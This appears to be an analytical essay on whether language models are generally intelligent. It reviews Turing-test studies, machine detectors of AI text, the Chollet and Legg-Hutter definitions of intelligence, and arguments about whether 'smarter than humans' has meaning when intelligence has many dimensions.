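Jones and Bergen also argue that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation. In a three-party test, a model has to seem more human than half the people it competes with, so they think superficial tricks aren't enough for it to succeed, though superficial flaws can make it fail. This argument is less convincing, because an interrogator who decides on the basis of a typo or a slang word will choose whichever witness uses them more convincingly, even if that witness is the model. Style was the most common kind of reason that interrogators gave.

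A more basic problem with inferring general intelligence from the pass is that the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without making the model more broadly competent. GPT-4.5 knew as much chemistry and reasoned as well in both conditions, yet among undergraduates it failed without the persona and passed with it. Without the persona, its win rate was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group, though it could do far more than ELIZA.

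Jones and Bergen concede to critics that the models didn't work out how to behave even though the basic prompt told them they were in a Turing test. Bergen told the university that models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how to do so. A later test in Finland provides evidence on whether that is still true.

### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because there is much less Finnish text to learn from and because people speak and chat in a Finnish quite unlike the formal written language. They preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance at telling the model from a human, but the judges did not.

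Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026. Each typed questions that went to another participant and to GPT-5.2, read both answers side by side, and said which was the human's. The researchers described the experiment to the model and had it write its own persona prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who writes short, slightly untidy messages, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions.

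In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce. But the study was too small to reliably detect even a fairly large difference. If judges could identify the model 65% of the time, it would still pass a test of this size about half the time. The researchers also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether the judges could identify one.

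The judges' mistakes are better evidence than the overall score. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness said not to worry so much about what others think, and the other said to start exercising sooner and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge decided that the human was the witness who had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form, but that witness was GPT-5.2. Sixteen judges gave colloquial language as a reason in 23 assessments. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

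These judges relied on an outdated rule, that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. Questions about the limits of language models may also have helped, but the numbers were too small to be sure. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a result depends partly on what judges believe AI can do. The same model could therefore pass this year and fail next year because people had learned what to look for.

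The Finnish result also weakens the objection to the persona prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote its own persona, which shows that a person doesn't always have to supply one. The result isn't directly comparable with the American study's, because the model was newer and the researchers asked it to think about how an imitator should behave.

### Rock climbers

Segersven and Arminen ran an earlier test among rock climbers, published in 2025. Segersven and Henttonen briefly report that the model got the facts about climbing right and used climbers' slang fluently, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

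A climber judging another climber can draw on years of shared experience, whereas a Prolific worker judging a stranger has only a general idea of a person, which almost any plausible answer fits. This may explain why the model's gaps showed among climbers. The result does not establish a permanent limit, since people also write about fear on a rock face and newer models may imitate them better. But the test does show that a model can sound right on a subject for several minutes before someone who knows the subject well notices what is missing.

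### A test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

The clearest failure is in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), where 97% of interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the computer. The researchers wanted to follow Turing's instructions closely, which they thought studies claiming a pass had not done. They set no time limit, and alongside the game between a computer and a person, they ran Turing's game in which a man pretends to be a woman.

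This result probably doesn't contradict Jones and Bergen's. GPT-4-Turbo was an earlier model than GPT-4.5, and persona instructions alone make a difference of nearly 40 points. In Jones and Bergen's own study, interrogators identified GPT-4o in 79% of games when it had no persona. Jones and Bergen also cite another three-party test, of an older model, with a detection rate above 90%.

The number of witnesses also matters. In an earlier two-party study, interrogators each talked to one witness and judged GPT-4 with a persona to be human 54% of the time. An interrogator with one witness can only compare it with an idea of how people write, but an interrogator with two can ask both the same question and compare their answers.

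The time limit may also have contributed, though it seems less likely to explain much. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's replication still couldn't reliably identify the model when given three times as long, and the Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Neither team tested the other's combination of model, prompt and time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The safest reading is that older models with less suitable prompts fail the three-party test, and that newer models with good prompts pass it against lay interrogators.

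### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, is a serious study with 1,916 human judges and more than 72,000 trials. In late October 2026, just after it appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, Antipov (2026) reported on it for a Russian technology site under a headline that doesn't fit it well, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* ("Humanity failed the Turing test, and the machines were cleverer than the judges").

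Most of the judges read a finished conversation, or looked at something like a photo caption or a one-word association, and said whether it came from a person or a machine, without talking to either. For conversations, they recognised human contributions 66% of the time and machine contributions 47% of the time. Many of the models were already old at the time. When two machines talked to each other, BlenderBot fooled judges most often, ahead of GPT-3.5, a far more capable model.

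Zhang and colleagues also built an app in which judges could question a person and GPT-3.5 live. The judges were right every time, but this is weak evidence, since according to Antipov there were only ten conversations. The judges could identify the model because it refused certain questions, handled personal subjects badly and showed too much knowledge of technical science. The timing and length of its messages may also have helped. In 188 trials with a Llama 3 model without its safety restrictions, the 28 judges made some mistakes, but they improved as the number of exchanges increased.

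The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline: people are poor at recognising a machine from a transcript, and being able to choose the questions can help a great deal. It provides little evidence about how current models would do under live questioning. Readers also struggled in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025). Given one real and one generated group discussion, they picked the real one 61% of the time, and they did not do significantly better with longer discussions.

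Results also vary with the format of the test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a single partner. Players correctly judged whether their partner was human 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. In their own experiment, Di Maio and colleagues put people and models in three-minute group chats, and the people still sometimes mistook models for humans. Speech is harder for machines to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time, so passing in text doesn't show that a model would pass in conversation generally.

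### Experts, rewards and longer tests

Marcus credits the researcher Toby Ord with spotting the weaknesses of the 2025 paper early, and wants trained judges to test models for hours. Jones and Bergen also suggest that future work could include tests of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback.

Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. These experts only read the answers and couldn't ask questions. When Zhang and colleagues told judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, the judges improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. In the Jones and Bergen experiments, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not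 consistently better interrogators.

The Finnish games were long, but the judges spent part of that time waiting for replies and answering someone else's questions, and they asked only about five questions each on average. The researchers raffled four €50 gift cards among the participants, which rewarded them for taking part rather than for judging correctly.

Software is the nearest thing so far to a trained judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could identify which of two conversations had a human witness, using 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators were right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for the statistical patterns of machine text, was right in 89%.

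The persona fooled the language models acting as judges almost as badly as it fooled people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the AI witness had no persona and 59% of the time when it had one. The persona hardly changed GPTZero's accuracy. GPTZero did badly only with ELIZA, which it identified 59% of the time, while the two best language models identified ELIZA every time. GPTZero detects patterns typical of text written by language models and does not assess whether a conversation makes sense.

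The model witnesses could therefore still be distinguished from people, because their text had traces that a program could find and a person in a hurry couldn't. This result shouldn't be given too much weight, since the best judges came out after the models they were judging and may have learned from those models' output. A detectable habit of word choice also isn't evidence about intelligence, any more than a foreign accent is. An expert interrogator would be more useful if they found questions the model couldn't answer, which GPTZero can't do.

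None of these studies tested a current model with expert interrogators who had hours to question it and a reward for being right, so it is still unknown whether such interrogators could reliably identify it as a machine, and how.

### How much of a model's ability the test reaches

A three-party test has an advantage over a fixed exam because the interrogator can ask anything and follow up on a weak answer, and no developer can prepare the model for the exact questions. The models in Jones and Bergen's study handled whatever several hundred strangers typed. No narrow system could have done that, so it is reasonable evidence that the models are competent across a wide range of ordinary conversation.

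Interrogators covered a much narrower range than they were allowed to. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in about 120 of the 1,023 games. If those games were spread evenly, GPT-4.5 with the persona faced such questions in about 30. Messages were limited to 300 characters, which is too short for a proof, a contract or a plan for a week's work, and nobody would expect a stranger in a chat to produce one.

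A longer test would not fully solve this, because the rules reward the model for seeming ordinary. Suppose an interrogator asks both witnesses a hard question about tax law, and the person says they have no idea. A model that doesn't know can say the same and look human, and so can a model that knows the answer. The prompt that GPT-5.2 wrote for the Finnish test allowed evasive answers and gaps in memory. The interrogator can't tell from the verdict whether the model was hiding an ability or lacked it.

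Zhang and colleagues found something similar with programs that write captions for photographs. The programs that scored higher on standard measures of caption quality were not reliably the ones that people mistook for humans. GIT scored higher than BLIP on those measures, but people mistook BLIP's captions for human ones more often. This is only one task, and conversation could be different, but it is a reason not to assume that a high win rate means a high level of skill.

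Segersven and Henttonen propose repeating the climbing test in many communities, with judges who know the subject and can recognise someone who doesn't. A witness who claims to be a nurse can't plausibly claim not to know the answer to a basic question about nursing, so ignorance would count against the model in such a test. Passes among nurses, electricians and tax lawyers would be evidence about several fields, which more rounds of small talk would not provide. They would still only be evidence about conversation, since a model could convince tax lawyers that it was one of them without ever having prepared a tax return.

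## What beating people at one task shows: calculators, macros and chess programs

Conversation tests don't test most kinds of work, so people who think language models are generally intelligent also point to tasks at which the models beat people. The usual counterexample is the calculator, which beats people at arithmetic but isn't generally intelligent.

### The calculator objection

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than anyone alive. A spreadsheet macro can add up 100,000 rows in a second, which would take a clerk more than three working days at one row a second. Nobody calls either of them generally intelligent, so a superhuman score on one task can't be enough to show general intelligence. Yarrow Bouchard makes the same point in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum: "On the wrong benchmark, a calculator is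 superintelligent." Bouchard adds that the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, rose very fast in the 2010s, yet nobody treats that rating as a measure of AGI.

People are also bad at some of the tasks machines beat them at, such as arithmetic. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains solve much harder problems whenever they catch a ball.

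None of this shows that language models lack general intelligence. Accountants can do arithmetic too, and they are generally intelligent. To show that language models are not, a critic would have to show that they resemble calculators in the ways that make calculators narrow.

### Four machines compared

| | Calculator | Spreadsheet macro | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of task can it do without reprogramming? | A few operations on numbers | One chore | Playing and analysing chess | Thousands, if someone can describe them |
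| Who turns the problem into the machine's input? | The user, who chooses the sum | The programmer, who fixes the steps and the layout | The programmer, who encodes the board and the rules | Largely the model, working from an ordinary request |
| What happens when the task changes? | The user chooses another sum | It stops or gives a wrong total until someone edits it | It follows the old rules until someone rewrites it | It can often follow a change that someone describes, but may slip back into the familiar version |
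| Can it learn a new task? | No | No | Usually not, though developers can retrain some engines for other board games | Yes, from instructions and examples, but what it picks up in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it |

Suppose a shop took £50,000 in September and £40,000 in October, and the owner wants to know why sales fell. A macro can add up the sales column for each month and report the totals, almost instantly and without error. It has no step for finding a cause, because nobody wrote one. If someone has inserted a column since last month, the macro may also add up the wrong figures.

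The owner could instead give the spreadsheet to a model and ask why sales fell. A model that did this well might first count the purchases. If there were 2,500 in September and 2,000 in October, averaging £20 in both months, people bought less often but spent as much each time. Sorting by day might show that weekday purchases held steady at 1,500 while Saturday purchases fell from 1,000 to 500, and that two of October's four Saturdays had no sales. The model could then ask whether the shop had been closed, and the owner might remember that roadworks had shut the street. To get the totals right, the model would probably write and run a short program much like the macro.

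The owner asked a question, and the model worked out which sums would help to answer it. A person using the macro has to work that out themselves. The model is also less dependable than the macro, since it might blame a new competitor without checking the Saturdays. The calculator analogy therefore fails on breadth and on who frames the problem, but these differences don't show how often the model gets the answer right.

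Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades a system's performance separately from its breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version that lists calculator software as narrow and not AI. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are also narrow, though they perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the scale classed the chatbots of around 2024 as general but gave them the lowest grade, roughly level with an unskilled person, which is now out of date. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider "narrow" and "general" too coarse and propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

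### Why chess says more about a person

In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett quotes Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their guess was reasonable because people who play chess well plan ahead, study books and learn from their defeats. Deep Blue won in 1997 without doing most of this, and its victory taught researchers little about human thought.

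In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that we can infer general intelligence from a person's skill because of how people acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. We can't make the same inference about a program that engineers built to play chess, because it didn't acquire its skill that way.

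Chollet argues that critics were right to say chess programs weren't thinking, though some people accuse such critics of changing the standard whenever a machine does something clever. He attributes the intelligence to the engineers, whose minds could have taken on many other problems, and compares the finished program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

This argument is persuasive about Deep Blue but less so about a system that learned from data, and Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent. His argument does mean that a test score should be interpreted differently for a model than for a person. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably learn an unfamiliar area of law, because the graduate had to learn the other areas too. A model may have got the same score by training on far more practice questions than any student could read.

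### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turn breadth into a formula. They start from a definition in words: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment can be any game, puzzle or job that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. The agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

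Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
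- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A simple environment has a low K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Σ means that we add up the results, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total.

A toy example compares three systems in four environments. The specialist is perfect in the third environment and useless in the others, the generalist scores 0.6 in all four, and the bundle combines two specialists in one system.

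| Environment | Weight | Specialist | Generalist | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Third | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The specialist beats the generalist in the third environment but still scores far lower overall. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. That learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can learn easy patterns in many environments.

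The bundle is more troubling, because it beats the generalist while failing completely at half the environments. If all four had equal weights of 0.25, the bundle would score 0.5 and the generalist would be ahead again at 0.6. So the ranking depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects that justification. Their weighting also gives familiar work almost no weight. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, and running a shop would take many more bits to describe.

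Nobody can calculate a language model's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation and acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. The formula still shows clearly why one superhuman skill adds little to an agent's score. However, the score depends only on the rewards the agent earns, not on whether the agent or its programmers worked out what to do.

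### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. What a system can already do is skill, and he argues that developers can "buy" as much of it as they like, either by programming in the solution or by supplying enough training data. For each task, his formula is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

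He then averages the results over the tasks, giving more weight to the valuable ones. Priors are the part of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it gets while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the system has to work out for itself, because neither the developers' work nor the practice supplies it. All three are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution, though experience can add up to more than 1 for a slow learner, which needs to meet the same information repeatedly.

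Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25. The second needs experience of 1.9, so it scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. A test of their final skill alone would give both the same result. A calculator scores zero at multiplication because it starts with the whole solution and doesn't have to generalise.

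OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, is one of Chollet's examples of skill that comes from extensive training rather than general ability. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

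Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has difficulties. A surgeon who took twice as long as a colleague to train may operate just as well, and a patient has no reason to care who learned faster. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our ordinary idea of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet says his definition is not the one true definition.

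Adequate competence across many tasks, including ones a system wasn't prepared for, is an easier standard than Chollet's in one respect, because the amount of text a model needed in training doesn't matter if it can then handle unfamiliar tasks. It is harder than Legg and Hutter's standard in another respect, because an agent that does very well only at tasks its developers prepared it for would not meet it.

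### The argument from generality

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) writes that the key word in artificial general intelligence is "general", and he thinks language models have already achieved it. Developers trained every earlier landmark system, such as AlphaGo, for one purpose, and it did nothing else. They trained language models for one purpose too, and were surprised by how much else the models could do.

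Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to 2020, when OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a paper on its model GPT-3. Sloan says GPT-3 did better at a wide range of language tasks than systems trained for those tasks. This is a little generous, since GPT-3 beat those systems at some tasks and fell well short at others. But people could give GPT-3 a new task without further training, by describing it and showing a few examples, which they can't do with a calculator or chess engine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, had made a similar case, comparing the models of their day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Marcus, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called their argument goalpost-shifting.

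A computer such as ENIAC is general only in the sense that people can program it to do almost anything. A language model may be general only in the same sense, if each prompt is just a program in English. Whether a prompt is like a program depends on how much of the solution it contains. A macro that totals sales contains every step, whereas the prompt "why did sales fall?" contains no steps for finding the answer. A ten-page prompt that spells out each step is much closer to a macro.

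Sloan grants that models have severe limits. They can't operate in most of the physical world, and they fail at some tasks that involve only symbols. Sloan says they have "immediate generality", meaning that they can respond at once to almost anything, but lack the "eventual generality" of a diligent person who works at an unfamiliar problem until they solve it. Sloan argues that if we have begun to distinguish kinds of generality, we are already looking at AGI.

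That last step needs more support. Sloan is right that a system that handles thousands of tasks from plain requests differs in kind from a tool, and the calculator objection doesn't refute this. But the generality a person eventually develops lets them take on work that nobody prepared them for. If models lacked that ability, they would fall short of general intelligence despite their great breadth.

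### A very large bundle of skills

The reply is that a model may be a very large collection of trained skills. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data. On this view, if a model can do more things because its developers trained it on more things, that is not evidence that it generalises. Chollet similarly argues that adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't turn it from a test of skill into a test of general ability if the developers know all the tasks in advance.

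Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had practised 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only about 23 years, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times faster. Some leading players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because opponents who played it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing from them.

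AlphaStar is a narrow system, though, and it spent the 60,000 years in training. A language model's training is also enormously inefficient, but a user can then teach the trained model the rules of a made-up card game in a paragraph. Bouchard's comparison shows that both kinds of system learned slowly in training, but not how well a language model adapts once people are using it.

A set of skills also becomes more general if the skills can be combined. A collection of 1,000 separate macros provides only 1,000 tools, but a model that could combine 1,000 skills three at a time would have about 166 million combinations, too many for anyone to have trained it on each one. Answering the question about the shop's sales took arithmetic, some knowledge of retail and the judgment to ask about closures. A model that can combine these for a shop it has never encountered is doing more than retrieving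 a stored routine, even if it learned each skill separately.

Bouchard went further and claimed in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. That claim is now out of date. Sloan noted in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge had announced a proof, made with the help of AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No model could have copied that proof from its training data. But proving theorems is a familiar kind of task, which developers train models to do, so a new proof is weaker evidence of generality than competence at a new kind of task.

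### Evidence that would separate the two

A large enough bundle of single-task programs could score the same as a generally intelligent system on familiar tasks. Their scores should differ on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before, and Chollet says a test of general ability has to use such tasks. An early definition of AGI quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) included learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. In *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that human-like general intelligence requires success at tasks far outside the training data.

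Examiners can test this by changing a familiar task and comparing the model's drop in performance with people's. Suppose a model solves 90% of ordinary chess puzzles but only 40% after the examiners change how the knight moves, while club players go from 60% to 50%. The model was better at the ordinary puzzles, but much of its skill didn't carry over to the new rules. A drop to only 80% would be hard to explain with the bundle theory.

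Testing whether a model improves with practice would provide separate evidence. In a long Turing test, for example, the interrogator could teach the machine a new game. Examiners could also give people and models twenty rounds of a newly invented job, with feedback after every round, and compare how much they improve and how much of that improvement remains a week later. Letting the model take notes would be fair, since people take notes at work.

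The examiners would also have to record how much help each system got. If engineers spend a month building special software so a model can do the new job, the engineers have done much of the adapting. A new employee gets instructions and a few examples, so a fair comparison would give the model about the same.

Solving one kind of puzzle can't show that a model is generally intelligent. Chollet built a set of grid puzzles called ARC to test how well a system learns new tasks, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for its own class of puzzle. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* similarly argues that a model's inability to play hangman was a sign that it was far from AGI, but that a later model wouldn't be AGI just because it could play. A model would have to succeed at new tasks in many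 unrelated fields.

The tasks also have to stay secret until the test, because developers can prepare for any kind of problem they know about. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Chollet concludes that the program only carried out Evans's own solution to the puzzles.

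## Whether "smarter" has a meaning when intelligence has many dimensions

A model may handle new tasks better than people in some fields and worse in others. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept".

### Kelly's argument

Nobody has a measurement that ranks animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. We could rank them if intelligence were like loudness, which is how Kelly thinks people picture it, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end and future machines beyond them. Zoologists have many measurements of many kinds of thinking, and people don't come first on all of them. Kelly says that a squirrel, for example, can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns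 for years.

The essay contains two further claims, which need separate evidence. Kelly says that human minds are not general-purpose, because they evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He also says that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He concludes that no single machine will outperform us at everything we do.

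The claim about trade-offs is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. To predict that no machine will beat us at everything, Kelly has to know what beating us at everything would be. "Smarter than humans" can at least mean that, even if he is right that no machine will ever do it.

The computer scientist Edward Felten based his reply on that meaning. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he points out that playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better at it than Felten, because each beats him at every one of those skills. Felten expects that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake us gradually, in more and more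 dimensions, rather than at a single moment.

A reader objected that we know the component skills of centre field much better than those of intelligence. This is a fair point, because a longer list of skills gives the weaker player more chances to be better at one of them. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), Kelly had ChatGPT suggest 49 elements of thinking, and he expects there are many more. If the list includes remembering where acorns are, people don't beat squirrels at everything, so our being smarter than squirrels must mean something else.

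### Dominance and weights

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. But in many pairs neither mind dominates the other, which is why mathematicians call dominance a partial order.

Suppose two minds get marks out of 10 for knowledge, learning on the job and practical sense. A gets 9, 3 and 5, and B gets 6 for each. A knows more, but B is better at the other two. To say which is smarter overall, we have to decide how much each ability counts.

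| | Knowledge | Learning | Practical sense | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.67 | 7.0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

B has the higher average with equal weights, but A does if knowledge counts for 60% of the total. If the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher average whenever knowledge counts for more than 40%. But when one mind dominates another, it has the higher average under every set of positive weights.

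Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the scale the examiners use for each test. If they marked knowledge out of 20 and kept the other scales the same, A would have (18, 3, 5) and B would have (12, 6, 6). A would then win with equal weights too, by 8.67 to 8.

Counting how many abilities each mind wins avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. If three minds have the scores X = (3, 2, 1), Y = (2, 1, 3) and Z = (1, 3, 2), then X beats Y on two abilities, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. "Beats people at most tasks" is a count of this kind, so on its own it can't support a ranking from least to most intelligent.

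The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023), connect this difficulty to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. They treat each dimension as a voter who ranks the candidates. Arrow's theorem then implies that, with at least three candidates, no method that uses only these rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
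- It puts one candidate above another if every dimension does.
- It compares two candidates without regard to how the others did.
- It doesn't let one dimension decide every case.
- It always produces a complete and consistent order.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden don't conclude that words like "intelligent" are meaningless. One way to avoid that conclusion is to use the sizes of the gaps between minds as well as their rankings, as a weighted average does. Many sets of weights are acceptable, so "smarter" is vague, much as "bald" is. If the same mind comes out ahead under all the acceptable weights, it is definitely smarter, even if it doesn't dominate the other. If the result depends on which acceptable weights are used, as it may for A and B, there is no definite answer.

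Some abilities may be harder to average than others. We can say that one person remembers twice as many digits as another, but perhaps we can say only that one person is funnier than another, not by how much. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem that seems to rule out any overall ranking based on such a mix of measurements. They argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement, but they don't propose a particular ranking method.

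The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses chimpanzees to show that one mind can be smarter than another without being better at everything. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's argument, it would therefore be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Suppose a person scores 5 for short-term memory and 9 for everything else, while a chimpanzee scores 7 and 3. The chimpanzee would have the higher overall score only if short-term memory counted for more than three quarters of the total, and it's hard to imagine anyone defending that weight.

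Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to list all the possible goals and environments, let alone weight them. They add that for any formula that gives a mind an overall score, another formula would be about as plausible and give a very different result. This is a strong objection to precise scores, and to placing mice, people and machines on a single scale. It is weaker against rough comparisons, such as their own claim that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

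Knowing the task can narrow the choice of weights much further. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), Kelly divides human-like intelligence into knowledge, a sense of how the physical world works, and continuous learning. He says driving a car chiefly needs the sense of the physical world, while answering questions mostly needs knowledge, and he thinks language models already know far more than people. So even on his view, it makes sense to call a model better than a person at answering questions. Someone choosing between A and B for an enquiry desk could reasonably give knowledge most of the weight and pick A. For a job that changes every week, they should probably pick B.

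### How often one mind would dominate another

Suppose we pick two minds at random from the same population and compare them on ten abilities. If the abilities are independent, so that how good a mind is at one doesn't help predict how good it is at the others, the first mind has a one in two chance of winning each comparison. Its chance of winning all ten is 1/2 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. With 49 abilities, as in Kelly's table, it would be about 1 in 563 trillion.

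Correlation makes dominance much more common. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, whichever mind won at one would win at all of them, so the first mind would have a 1 in 2 chance of winning at everything. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the two minds on each ability behaves like a separate random number for that ability minus one random number that all the abilities share. The first mind wins at all ten when the shared number is the lowest of the eleven, which happens 1 time in 11. With 49 abilities, the chance is still 1 in 50.

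The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how often one mind will beat another at everything. That also depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated across minds, which researchers can measure for language models by comparing their scores across benchmarks.

These figures are for two minds from the same population, and a machine needn't be evenly matched with people. If it had a 90% chance of beating a particular person at each of ten independent abilities, it would beat that person at all ten about 35% of the time. If its chance at each ability were 99%, it would win at all ten about 90% of the time.

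### Do trade-offs rule out a machine that beats us at everything?

Mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems give some support to Kelly's claim about trade-offs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes one about learning to sort things into two classes. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right.

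Suppose, for example, that the sky is either blue or green each day, and a learner sees three days and predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Whatever the learner sees on the first three days, two sequences fit, one ending in blue and the other in green, so its prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Over all 16 sequences, it is right half the time, whether it looks for patterns, flips a coin or always predicts a change.

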